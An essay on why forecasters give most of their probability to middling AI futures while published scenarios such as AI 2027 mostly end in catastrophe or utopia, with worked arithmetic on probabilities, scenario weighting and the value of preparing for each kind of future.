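# Middling AI futures: how likely forecasters think them and how often scenarios depict them

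## What is being compared, and what counts as a middling future

People who estimate the probabilities of different long-run effects of advanced AI usually give more than half the probability to futures that are neither a catastrophe nor a utopia, but the best-known written stories about those effects mostly end in one or the other.

The probabilities come from surveys of AI researchers, standing panels of experts and online prediction platforms. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes one such panel, LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP and surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public each month on what they expect of AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. The scenarios come from bloggers, academics, think tanks and governments. Some are a few paragraphs long, while others, such as the British Government Office for Science's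 *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), are full-length reports that civil servants use to test a policy against several futures.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a stated probability, date or quantity for a defined outcome. For example, in spring 2026 LEAP's panelists forecast the length of the software tasks, in hours of a human expert's time, that AI models would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours. Before the survey had closed, METR, which makes these measurements, published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. When the year is over, anyone can compare the forecast with the measurement and see how far off it was.

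A scenario is a written account of how the future might unfold, with or without a stated probability. The usage is older than the AI debate, and climate research has developed it furthest. A workshop report from the IPCC (2023), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, describes scenarios as plausible and internally consistent descriptions of the future that are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Institutions that write about AI have mostly adopted this usage. The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of its five scenarios as out of scope. The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak also decline to assign probabilities to theirs in *Five Worlds of AI*. But scenarios can be paired with probabilities, as in a workshop that Metaculus, a prediction platform, ran with the Future of Life Institute, which combined scenarios for 2030 with probabilistic forecasts.

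A story has one ending, while a forecaster can spread belief over many. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 64% of respondents to a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Such a respondent could write a story about extinction in good faith and still think extinction unlikely.

A probability distribution divides 100% among outcomes that do not overlap and that cover every possibility. The scenarios in published sets overlap and leave some outcomes out, as their creators acknowledge, so nine doom stories out of twenty do not imply a 45% chance of doom. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to include elements of each of its scenarios, or to move from one to another. Aaronson and Barak concentrate on extreme cases and say the world may end up in a mixture of them,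 or somewhere they have not described.

The probability of a single storyline is a slippery thing in any case. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each step has an 80% chance of happening given that the previous ones did. The whole story then has a probability of $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, and every further detail lowers it. Participants in the IPCC workshop went further and held that nobody can define the likelihood of an individual scenario, although one can estimate a bounded range. They also drew a distinction that carries over directly to AI. Climate scientists assess how likely a physical outcome is under a given social and economic narrative, and do not thereby assess the narrative. In symbols, for an outcome $X$ and a set of scenarios $s$ that do not overlap and leave nothing out,

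$$P(X) = \sum_s P(X \mid s)\,P(s).$$

A good scenario exercise may be very informative about $P(X \mid s)$, the chance of the outcome if the scenario's assumptions hold. But we can't work out the chance of the outcome itself without $P(s)$, the chance that those assumptions hold.

The share of scenarios that depict a kind of future is not an estimate of its probability. For its original set, the Government Office for Science took five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and who has access to it, and fixed two extreme values for each, giving $2^5 = 32$ combinations. The team discarded the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. In the updated set of 2026, two scenarios have AI progress slowing, two have it continuing and one has it taking off. These counts should not be read as probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, because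 the experts who voted on the original five were choosing for contrast. Counts from the catalogue *60+ Possible Futures* have the same limitation. Its compiler will add any future they think has at least a 0.01% chance, so a future at 0.01% and a future at 10% each take up one line.

Climate researchers have measured how much damage naive counting does. Beath, Smith and colleagues, in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, call the IPCC's database of emissions scenarios an "ensemble of opportunity", a serendipitous collection in which some models and projects supply far more entries than others. They give each scenario $i$ a weight

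$$gw_i = \frac{R(i)\,Q(i)}{D(i)},$$

where $R$ stands for its relevance to the question, $Q$ for its quality, and $D$ grows with its resemblance to other scenarios in the collection. Among the 97 scenarios that keep warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, correcting for resemblance moved the median year of net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from 2098 to 2088. The median year of net-zero carbon dioxide emissions hardly moved. So a raw count can be badly off or nearly right, and one finds out which only by doing the correction. Even the corrected weights are not probabilities, since nothing in the formula refers to how likely a scenario is.

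### Four scales for the middle

An extreme outcome is either a catastrophe (human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or mass death) or a utopia (radical and lasting flourishing). A middling world is a future with advanced AI that is neither. It can still involve major change, such as mass unemployment, cures for most cancers, or both.

Counting middling futures requires numerical boundaries. "Mass death" is the easiest boundary to quantify. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a major catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people today. By that threshold, an AI-assisted pandemic that killed 5% would count as middling, which few readers would expect.

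The sources are hard to compare because they do not all measure the same thing. They use four scales: how good the outcome is, whether civilisation continues in a recognisable form, how large AI's impact is compared with that of earlier technologies, and how fast AI progresses by a given year.

The scale of goodness comes closest to the definition above. AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. The three inner categories are the natural middle, and together they received more than half of the total. However, the survey's example of "extremely good" was rapid growth in human flourishing.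 Much of the world had that in the twentieth century, and hardly anyone would call the result a utopia, so some of what respondents put in the top category may belong in the middle.

One question Aaronson and Barak use to sort their worlds is whether civilisation recognisably continues. Every world where it does counts as the middle here, including one in which AI serves surveillance, destroys jobs on a huge scale and enriches a tiny elite. On the scale of goodness, that world is at best "on balance bad", and many people would put it lower. Aaronson and Barak remark that the same future could look like a success to some people and a dystopia to others.

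LEAP measures the size of AI's impact with the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician and writer Nate Silver devised. By Silver's definition, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, the scale is logarithmic like the one for earthquakes, so each step up multiplies the impact. Credit cards are at Level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at Level 8 (the century), agriculture at Level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at Level 10 (the epoch). At the bottom end, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes LEAP's example of a "technology of the year", the VCR.

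Nobody has fixed where the middle of this scale ends, and the choice matters. By the Forecasting Research Institute's average figures, LEAP's experts put 35% of their probability for 2040 above the middle if Levels 9 and 10 both count as extreme, but 11% if only Level 10 does.

Governments and international bodies most often compare AI futures by speed of progress. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) has four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, capabilities stay roughly where they are. If it accelerates, AI systems match or surpass humans across most or all dimensions of capability. The middle consists of the two scenarios between these. LEAP also has a question about speed, which describes slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asks panelists what share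 of the panel will then pick each as the best match. A complete halt would best match slow progress, so we can't tell from the answers whether panelists expect a halt or steady but modest gains.

The speed of AI progress in a scenario leaves the quality of the outcome almost entirely open. In one of the Government Office for Science's two slow scenarios, security measures contain most harms and AI disrupts less than people expected. In the other, many workers lose their jobs and the same measures struggle. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), bases five scenarios on speed and on how concentrated control over AI is, and gives each two distinctly different endings. A scenario that stops in 2030 with society intact also ends too early to place on AI Impacts' long-run scale, so calling it "middling" means guessing what happens afterwards.

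A future in which AI changes a great deal can still be middling for human welfare. In one such future, AI matters as much as electricity did. Medicine and surveillance both improve, some wages rise while whole occupations disappear, and a century later historians still disagree about whether people were better off for it. This future is extreme compared with the effects of ordinary inventions, at Level 8 on the Technological Richter Scale with only two levels above it, but its effect on human welfare is "more or less neutral", the middle of AI Impacts' five categories. A commenter under Aaronson and Barak's post, Malcolm S, complained that their list had no world where civilisation changes dramatically and fairly quickly but the net value of the change remains a matter of opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panelists how good or bad the change will be separately from how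 large it will be, and any comparison of forecasts with scenarios has to keep those questions separate too.

### The gap as a subtraction

With one scale and one set of boundaries fixed, the mismatch becomes a number. The gap is the share of probability that forecasters give to middling worlds, minus the share of published scenarios that depict them:

$$G = p_M - \frac{n_M}{N},$$

where $p_M$ is the forecasters' probability for the middle, $n_M$ the number of middling scenarios and $N$ the number of all scenarios counted.

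In an invented example, forecasters give a 20% chance to catastrophe, 60% to a middling future and 20% to utopia. Of 20 scenarios, nine end in catastrophe, two in a middling future and nine in utopia. Middling futures therefore have a 60% forecast probability but make up only 10% of the scenarios, a gap of 50 percentage points.

Now look inside the middle. Part of it is lasting dystopia, say a permanent police state that a small human elite runs with the help of AI. Humans stay in control (a few of them), nobody dies in large numbers, and so by the letter of the definition this is a middling world. Many people would file it under catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the middle splits like this:

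| Outcome | Forecasters' probability | Scenarios on the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9 of 20 |
| Lasting dystopia | 15% | 1 of 20 |
| Rest of the middle | 45% | 1 of 20 |
| Utopia | 20% | 9 of 20 |

If lasting dystopia is not counted as a middling future, forecasters give middling futures a 45% probability, and 5% of scenarios depict them. The gap falls from 50 percentage points to 40 only because the definition changed.

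The gap need not fall. If $d_F$ is the share forecasters give the category that moves and $d_S$ is its share of the shelf, the new gap is $G - (d_F - d_S)$. The gap shrinks when $d_F$ is larger than $d_S$ and widens when it is smaller. If forecasters had given lasting dystopia only 5%, and both middling stories on the shelf had been dystopias, the gap would have risen to 55.

The choice of scenarios has at least as much effect. Adding ten government scenarios, eight of them middling, to the original 20 raises the middling share from 10% to 33% and narrows the gap to about 27 points. A figure for the gap is therefore of little use unless readers also know where the middle begins and ends, which scenarios were counted, and whether forecasters and scenario authors had the same period and the same kind of AI in mind.

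People who accept the gap disagree about what to make of it. Some think it misleads readers, because authors leave out what Quartz calls the "boring middle", where forecasters expect the world to end up. Others think scenarios are right to depict extremes even if the extremes are less likely. A third group thinks the forecasts are wrong, and that middling worlds are less likely, or would last less long, than the surveys suggest.

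## The view that scenarios mislead by leaving out the likeliest futures

People who think the gap does harm believe that the future will probably be middling, or at least could easily be, that writers seldom depict such a future, and that readers, some of them in government, take their expectations from what writers do depict. Their complaint depends on all three claims. Leaving out middling futures would mislead hardly anyone if those futures were improbable, and would do little damage if readers discounted what they read.

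The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They contrast their position with "both utopian and dystopian visions" of AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology can be normal in their sense and still have large effects. They think utopians and dystopians make the same mistake, which is to treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent (far more capable than any human). People who picture AI this way naturally suppose that everything depends on whether the new species turns out friendly, so they expect either paradise or ruin. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is a tool that people can keep control of, and that its effects depend on what companies, legislatures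 and courts do with it over several decades.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a reply to critics, argues that AI will take decades to change society because many steps must follow the development of a more capable model. Somebody has to turn the model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to restructure around it. Its main precedent is the electric dynamo, which had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned their factories around production lines.

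Narayanan and Kapoor call the future they describe "the median outcome" but don't give it a probability. They also argue that estimates of AI risk lack a sound basis, because forecasters have neither a record of similar past events nor a precise model to work from. The surveys that give middling futures more than half the probability consist of the same kind of personal judgment, so Narayanan and Kapoor can't consistently cite them. Their claim that a middling future is likely has to rest on the analogy with earlier technologies.

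Other critics do cite numbers. In Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* (2026), the investment writer Larry Swedroe complains of a debate "dominated by extremes", meaning predictions of 30% annual growth on one side and mass unemployment on the other. He contrasts these with a survey of about 560 people, including economists, employees of AI companies and forecasters with strong records. The median forecast across the expert groups was 2.5% annual growth. Even assuming that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected 3.3%. These are forecasts of economic growth, though, and moderate growth could coincide with an extreme political outcome such as a police state.

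### What readers take from the range

People who mostly read stories about AI that end in extinction or abundance may come to think these are the main possibilities. Narayanan and Kapoor say the superintelligence view has become so dominant that someone steeped in it "might not recognize" that another coherent view exists. The publisher Tim O'Reilly compares such beliefs to maps, which shape what people see whether or not they are right. Morris (2026) says in *VET* that exaggerated positions in traditional and social media threaten the public's understanding of AI. *AI as Social Technology* (2026) calls prophecy about AI a genre "more liable to confuse smart people and lead them astray" than to help with public action.

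None of these writers measures what readers believe. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) comes a little closer, because it examines particular texts. It takes one from each of three groups: a statement of the extinction risk by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that studies AI's present harms. The paper compares how each text describes the future and how much power it leaves people to change it, and concludes that such narratives narrow policy discussion to extreme scenarios. But a close reading of three manifestos can't show how they affected readers' beliefs, which takes experiments on readers. And DAIR's text, which focuses on present harms and on refusing harmful systems, doesn't depict an extreme outcome.

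The way scenarios are chosen can also mislead. A reader commenting on Aaronson and Barak's five worlds suspected that they had sorted possible worlds by outcome and then labelled each category with its most typical member. The categories look well separated because their typical members differ greatly, but two nearly identical worlds that differ in one person's decision might belong to different categories.

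In Aaronson and Barak's five worlds, for example, the utopia and the extinction scenario, "Paperclipalypse", both begin with AIs that resemble an alien civilisation far beyond ours. In the utopia, the AIs treat people kindly, either by careful design or merely as a by-product of their human origins. So a small difference could separate the two futures that look most different on the list, though a reader would not guess this from the descriptions. This doesn't straightforwardly help the case for middling futures, because if a small difference can turn a utopia into extinction, perhaps one can do the same to a middling world.

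### Planning for takeover or abundance

Some critics worry more about what governments do than about what the public believes. O'Shaughnessy (2023) raised an early version of this concern in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*. Narayanan and Kapoor have since explained why planning for the wrong future could do harm beyond wasting attention.

A government that fears an uncontrollable superintelligence will want as few organisations as possible to have powerful AI, so it may require licences to build advanced models or ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor call such measures nonproliferation. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, these measures concentrate the market in a few firms, and a flaw in one firm's model then affects every product built on it. A government that fears ordinary abuses of power will instead encourage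 competition and open models, which makes superintelligence harder to contain if it does arrive. Each policy can therefore backfire if the government expects the wrong future, and a compromise between the two doesn't remove the conflict.

The harms they think governments neglect include job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and democratic backsliding. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these harms matter far more than the catastrophic risks. They think governments can also neglect gains, because useful technology does not spread by itself. For instance, a US law passed in 2000 made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped online commerce grow.

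The survey that Swedroe describes includes an example of a harm between the extremes. The median economist expected unemployment of 5% to 6% in 2030 even with rapid AI progress. But with rapid progress the economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall, or some 10 million workers, to AI. The unemployment rate excludes people who have given up looking for work, so a government preparing for mass unemployment could watch that rate for years and miss the decline.

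At least one dramatic scenario has reached a government. Axios (2026), in *First look*, reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, a detailed narrative of the next few years of AI development that culminates in superhuman agents capable of taking control from humanity. That does not show what he then planned for. Officials can also choose from wider sets of scenarios, such as the British government's five, or those in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which run from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

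Many policies don't depend on the choice. Narayanan and Kapoor list some that would help in any future, including protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. The *AI 2027* team endorsed both, along with independent audits of AI developers, in a joint statement published by Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026) says the case for starting to act now on jobs doesn't depend on knowing whether AI will hollow out work, reshape it gradually or create new kinds. The argument that scenarios misdirect planning is therefore strong for policies such as licensing and open models, where the same measure helps in one future and hurts in another, but fairly weak for other policies.

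### How a moderate forecast sounds

In a debate between extinction and paradise, even the claim that AI will matter as much as electricity did can sound like denial. Morris's framework treats "AI Denial" and "AI Normalcy" as different narratives, but that distinction gets lost. Narayanan and Kapoor protest that "only in the Silicon Valley bubble" could anyone call their view sceptical, and add that their expectations for labour are at the aggressive end of the range among economists who study the subject. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) opens by attributing their essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, though its writer admits to sharing the wish and goes on to dispute the essay's substance.

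Moderates also attract less publicity. Quartz called their position "far less quotable", and Prospect described *AI as Normal Technology* as "much less hyped" than the work of forecasters such as Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*.

Still, the moderate view has received attention. Narayanan and Kapoor report that three *New York Times* opinion pieces discussed their essay in depth within a month, and that the *New Yorker* presented it alongside *AI 2027*. They describe the two as the most widely discussed frameworks for thinking about AI's future. According to the newsletter Slow Boring, relatively few people who raise safety concerns say humanity is doomed, and most of their opponents aren't really optimists. But even if few people hold the extreme views, most scenarios could still end in doom or paradise.

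Narayanan and Kapoor have not written a scenario. When the *AI 2027* team asks them what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will look pretty much like 2025. Pressed about 2035 or 2045, they decline to say, because "this kind of scenario forecasting is only a meaningful activity within their worldview". They think human choices leave the distant future too open, and that a technology's social effects are much harder to predict than its capabilities. This position is reasonable, but if the people who expect middling futures think writing scenarios is a mistake, other people will write most of them. Some of the gap between forecasts and scenarios will then reflect who is willing to write scenarios.

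### When an ordinary year passes

Critics also suspect that dramatic scenarios damage their writers' credibility. Lunt, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, thinks *AI 2027* is "way off" and looks forward to some gloating at Christmas 2027. The journalist Derek Thompson observed in May 2026 that, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. If the public reads *AI 2027* as a forecast and 2027 turns out ordinary, people may dismiss the next warning as well.

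The *AI 2027* team's stated forecasts are later than the title suggests. In the joint statement in Asterisk, three team members gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as they can but faster and more cheaply. They called its arrival in 2027 plausible but earlier than their medians, and agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that early 2029 would probably still look basically like the present. An ordinary 2027 would therefore be roughly what they expected, though readers who know only the title won't realize this.

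Kokotajlo's scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, has raised his standing. His interviewer in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) called its predictions "frighteningly accurate". Narayanan and Kapoor agree about the technology, but say that his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, and that he conceded this. The social predictions matter more for judging how middling the future will be.

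### Predicting the middle and wanting it written

Some people who want more attention paid to middling futures don't expect one, but Narayanan and Kapoor do. So does Lovre, whose personal essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* argues against the idea that the future will achieve either almost none or almost all of its potential value. Lovre expects a compromise between many parties, much like the present. In this view, weaker AIs will have changed the world, and probably made it more resilient, before any system could disempower humanity. Lovre also thinks it fairly likely that making AI share human aims is relatively easy, which makes ruin less likely, but doubts that humanity will use AI to pursue the most ambitious moral goals, which makes utopia less likely too.

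*A Medium Scenario* (2025) has a more modest stated aim, which is to illustrate a plausible future and its threats rather than predict exactly what will happen. In its story, AI has large effects but stays short of superintelligence. The socialist magazine Jacobin and the libertarian Cato Institute also favor a position between the extremes, for different reasons. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) describes an alternative to utopianism and apocalypse that people will get only if they constrain the technology industry's power, so it is more a goal than a forecast. The Cato Institute's *The AI Future* treats doomers and "excessive dreamers" as distractions from the long work of adjusting to change.

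Arguing that scenarios should include middling futures takes a weaker premise than predicting such a future. A future with a 10% chance may deserve a scenario if nobody has written one and governments would have to prepare for it differently. Narayanan and Kapoor, who do predict a middling future, say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong", since they regard most attempts to blend their view with that of *AI 2027* as incoherent. They have also publicly agreed that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

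## The view that scenarios should depict extremes even if they are less likely

A person can expect a middling future and still want scenario writers to concentrate on catastrophes and utopias. One reason is that the extremes matter more, so they may deserve attention out of proportion to their probability. Another is that a particular extreme story can be more likely than any particular middling story, even if middling futures as a group are more likely. A third is that military and corporate planners have long used scenarios to make themselves consider futures they would otherwise ignore.

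### How much preparation helps

Critics of military scenarios used to complain that only a paranoid person could think up the crises in them. Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist who co-founded the Hudson Institute, replied in the institute's *The Use of Scenarios* that a planner's responsibilities require him to be most interested in how things can go wrong. In the institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*, he accepted even fairly implausible scenarios if they draw attention to an "unlikely but absolutely important event".

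To see when this is right, multiply the probability $p$ of a future by the loss $L$ it would bring, and then by the share $a$ of that loss that preparation would avoid:

$$V = p \times L \times a.$$

Here are some invented numbers:

| Future | Probability | Loss | Avoidable share | Value of preparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, hard to avoid | 5% | 1,000 | 1% | 0.5 |
| Middling harm | 70% | 20 | 10% | 1.4 |
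| Catastrophe, easier to avoid | 5% | 1,000 | 5% | 2.5 |

Catastrophe has an expected loss of 50, against 14 for the middling harm. But if preparation can avoid only 1% of the catastrophe, preparing for the middling harm is worth nearly three times as much. Preparing for catastrophe is worth more only once the avoidable share passes 2.8%. I doubt anyone knows whether the true share is 1% or 5%, so the argument from stakes depends heavily on a number that is mostly guesswork.

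Assuming a larger loss doesn't remove the problem. Someone who counts all the people who would otherwise have lived after an extinction might put the loss at 1,000,000. An avoidable share of 0.01% then already gives a value of 5, but a share of 0.001% gives only 0.5, and it is even harder to tell those two shares apart.

Aaronson and Barak think very little of the risk in their extinction world is avoidable. If almost anyone with a few billion dollars can build a self-improving AI, they argue, ordinary regulation could delay extinction by a few years at most, and only something like a militarily enforced worldwide ban might prevent it. They conclude that one might want to focus on the other scenarios regardless of how likely extinction is. They see much more for regulators to do in their two middling worlds with powerful AI, where antitrust and open-science rules could keep a good outcome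 from turning into a dystopia. So although they chose to describe extreme cases, they also give a reason to plan for middling ones. This reasoning assumes that many people could build such an AI. If only three or four companies could, governments could do more to prevent extinction.

The value of preparing now also depends on how much more of a loss it would avoid than preparing later. In *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, finds it plausible that AI will take many years to get from automating programming to superintelligence, but he considers such slow transitions "less pressing" because people can do something about them later. A slow transition need not end in a middling world, but the same reasoning applies to middling harms. If people can still prevent nine tenths of the avoidable middling harm by preparing later, the middle row of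 the table falls from 1.4 to 0.14, below even the first row. Some middling harms do require early preparation, however, such as an AI-assisted police state, which is easier to prevent than to overthrow.

Writing an extreme scenario can help show how avoidable the extreme is. Lifland's team tried for some time to write a happy ending in which humanity survives even if a pause of two or three months isn't enough to make AI safe. They had trouble making it realistic because it required such demanding geopolitical assumptions. In the happy ending they published, humanity is lucky. This is weak evidence, since it reflects what a few people could imagine, but it is relevant because the stakes argument needs an estimate of how avoidable the extreme is.

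The formula also leaves out the losses from preparing for a feared future that doesn't come. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell dealt with this in the 1970s, when Wack ran its scenario planning. By 1973 his planners were sure that an oil shock was coming, but they also wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which it arrived 5 or 15 years late. These were roughly the times the company needed to bring a new facility into service and to pay it off, respectively. The phantoms allowed Shell to estimate how much it would regret having prepared too early. A government considering restrictions on powerful AI could make a similar estimate, but it would need a middling scenario to do so.

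Where the stakes argument succeeds, it shows that preparing for catastrophe is valuable, but not that another catastrophe story would be. The first detailed account of an AI takeover may change what officials prepare for, but the twentieth probably changes very little. The argument works less well for utopias. It can be adapted to cover gains that people would miss if they failed to prepare, and Wack, in a passage that Rohrbeck Heger's *Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019) quotes, thought that discovering new options was in the long run a more important use of scenarios than anticipating risk. But Aaronson and Barak suppose that if we knew we were heading for their utopia, regulation would be unnecessary, except perhaps to speed things up.

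### A likely class of unlikely stories

Suppose middling futures have a total probability of 70%, divided equally among 100 storylines, and extreme futures have 10%, divided equally among five. The other 20% covers futures nobody has thought of, each very unlikely. Each middling storyline then has a probability of 0.7%, and each extreme one 2%. A writer who wants to depict the modal scenario, the single most likely storyline, should therefore choose an extreme one, even though middling futures are seven times as likely overall.

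The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on how finely one divides the stories. If one splits each of the five extreme stories into ten versions, for example according to which weapon the AI uses, each version has a probability of 0.2%, and each middling story is likelier than any of them. Lifland similarly says of his own team's work that which course of events counts as likeliest depends on the level of abstraction. There is some reason to think that extreme futures come in fewer broad versions. Lifland's team thinks that once misaligned AIs (AIs whose goals conflict with human ones) run everything, the end is "overdetermined" and the particular weapon hardly matters. A middling future, by contrast, depends on many decisions by legislatures and companies. But the routes to an AI takeover may be as varied as the routes to a middling future.

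The calculation can also go the other way. Lifland gives the example of some very dramatic event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who asks every month what is most likely to happen next will leave it out every time. Over two years, the probability that no such event occurs is

$$0.97^{24} \approx 0.48,$$

so it is slightly more likely than not that at least one does. Yet the uneventful storyline is still the likeliest by a long way, because a story in which the event happens once, in the seventh month, has a probability of only about 1.5%. In this case the modal scenario is more ordinary than the future will probably be. Lifland calls this way of writing "degenerate" and suspects that *AI 2027* should have contained more strange events than it does. That is a good reason to write eventful stories, but a world can have plenty of wars, crashes and scandals and still be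 middling.

The calculation also doesn't justify a collection made up entirely of extreme scenarios. If 20 writers with the probabilities above each told the single most likely story, all 20 would write about an extreme. If they picked stories in proportion to their probability, about 14 would write about a middling future and two about an extreme one. A single honest author may well write an extreme story, but a reader who wants to know the range of likely futures would learn more from the second group.

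### What was modal about *AI 2027*

The best-known example of a scenario that people call modal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), which has two endings. In one, AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other it stays under the control of a small group. In the foreword, the team calls the story its best guess, writes that its "goal is predictive accuracy," and adds that being concrete meant depicting one of many possible futures.

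The choice of 2027 was partly an accident. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the lead author, Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for an intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept 2027 because it was still the single year he thought most likely, and because changing it "would be annoying". Other members had later medians, so Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than most of the outcomes the team expected.

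An event can be more likely to happen in one year than in any other, and still probably happen later or never. For example, a forecaster might give 5% to dates before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, and 12% to 2029, and spread the rest thinly over the following decades. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029, but the event has a 75% chance of happening after 2027 or never. Forecasts of AI milestones often have this shape because the possible dates can't go far into the past but can go far into the future.

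Using the most likely year also doesn't make the whole story the most likely one. Lifland says the team tried to choose what it thought most likely on the main points, such as whether the AIs are misaligned and how far the government gets involved. But he recalls that it gave the particular goals it assigned to its AIs a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He puts the chance that misaligned AIs would kill all humans below 50%, and says many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story.

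The team is least confident in the extreme part of the story. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a role-playing exercise that begins in the story's April 2027, the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Players have reached many different outcomes in more than 30 runs. Most runs end with superintelligence, which sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes doesn't, and a few escalate into a world war.

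Many readers missed the difference between a mode and a median, so in November 2025 the team added an explanation to the foreword. Two months later, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed newspapers that had compared the old mode with a new median, which made the revision look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median for AI that outperforms top human experts at practically all cognitive tasks had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Lifland told Filan that the modal year for both of them was still around 2028 or 2029. In its first-quarter 2026 update, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier again because AI agents had improved at programming faster than it expected.

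The team thinks its main storyline is close to the most likely one, and Filan notes that it considers the ending in which nearly everyone dies more likely than the happier one. So it doesn't quite hold the view that writers should depict extremes even if they are less likely. Lifland's other reasons for writing were that hardly any scenarios followed an AI takeover from beginning to end, and that a story makes the danger feel more real than an abstract argument does. Kokotajlo and Lifland hoped the story would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare. They wrote the happier ending partly so that readers wouldn't think them more confident of doom than they were. The team also offered $2,500 for any high-quality alternative scenario, though Lifland was disappointed by what people sent in.

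The team's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a proposal and not a prediction, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who introduce an interview with Kokotajlo about it. It therefore should not be read as evidence of what the team expects. Axios reports that the plan calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. Kahn called this kind of scenario "normative" because the writer starts with a future worth reaching or avoiding and works out what could lead there. He thought such scenarios could be useful even when the goal was fairly implausible.

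### Stretching what people consider

Kahn insisted that scenarios are not meant to predict. He valued plausibility, but warned against keeping to the most plausible or probable situations, because people tend to assume that the future will resemble the present and events keep surprising them. *Scenario Planning*, an article by the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker in MIT Sloan Management Review, opens with an example from the early twentieth century, when a general proposed that aeroplanes might sink battleships and the US Secretary of War offered to stand on the bridge of one while the general tried.

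Aaronson and Barak use extremes for a slightly different purpose, to show by contrast which assumptions lead to which outcomes. They took this approach from the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds corresponding to different answers to open problems in complexity theory, though his worlds, unlike theirs, are mutually exclusive. They hope that the contrast will help ground the debate about AI's risks, and it makes sense to give no probabilities for that purpose.

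Wack argues for scenarios by pointing to the failures of forecasting. Forecasts are often right, he says, because the world often doesn't change much, but they fail when people need them most. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982. It shrank by 1.8%. Forecasts that favour a middling AI future might likewise be accurate for years and then miss a sudden change. But someone who predicted a deep recession every year would have been wrong far more often.

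According to Wack, Shell's planners considered a sharp rise in oil prices the most likely future, though people often cite their work, the tradition's most famous success, as proof that companies should think about unlikely ones. In September 1972 his team presented six scenarios in two groups. In one group, a disruption of the oil supply sent prices up sharply. In the other, the world somehow had enough oil. One of these calmer scenarios needed three "miracles", including huge oil finds in several regions at once. In another, the world muddled through, and Wack admits that his team "couldn't rationally justify" it. The planners included these middling futures mainly to show managers how far-fetched business as usual had become.

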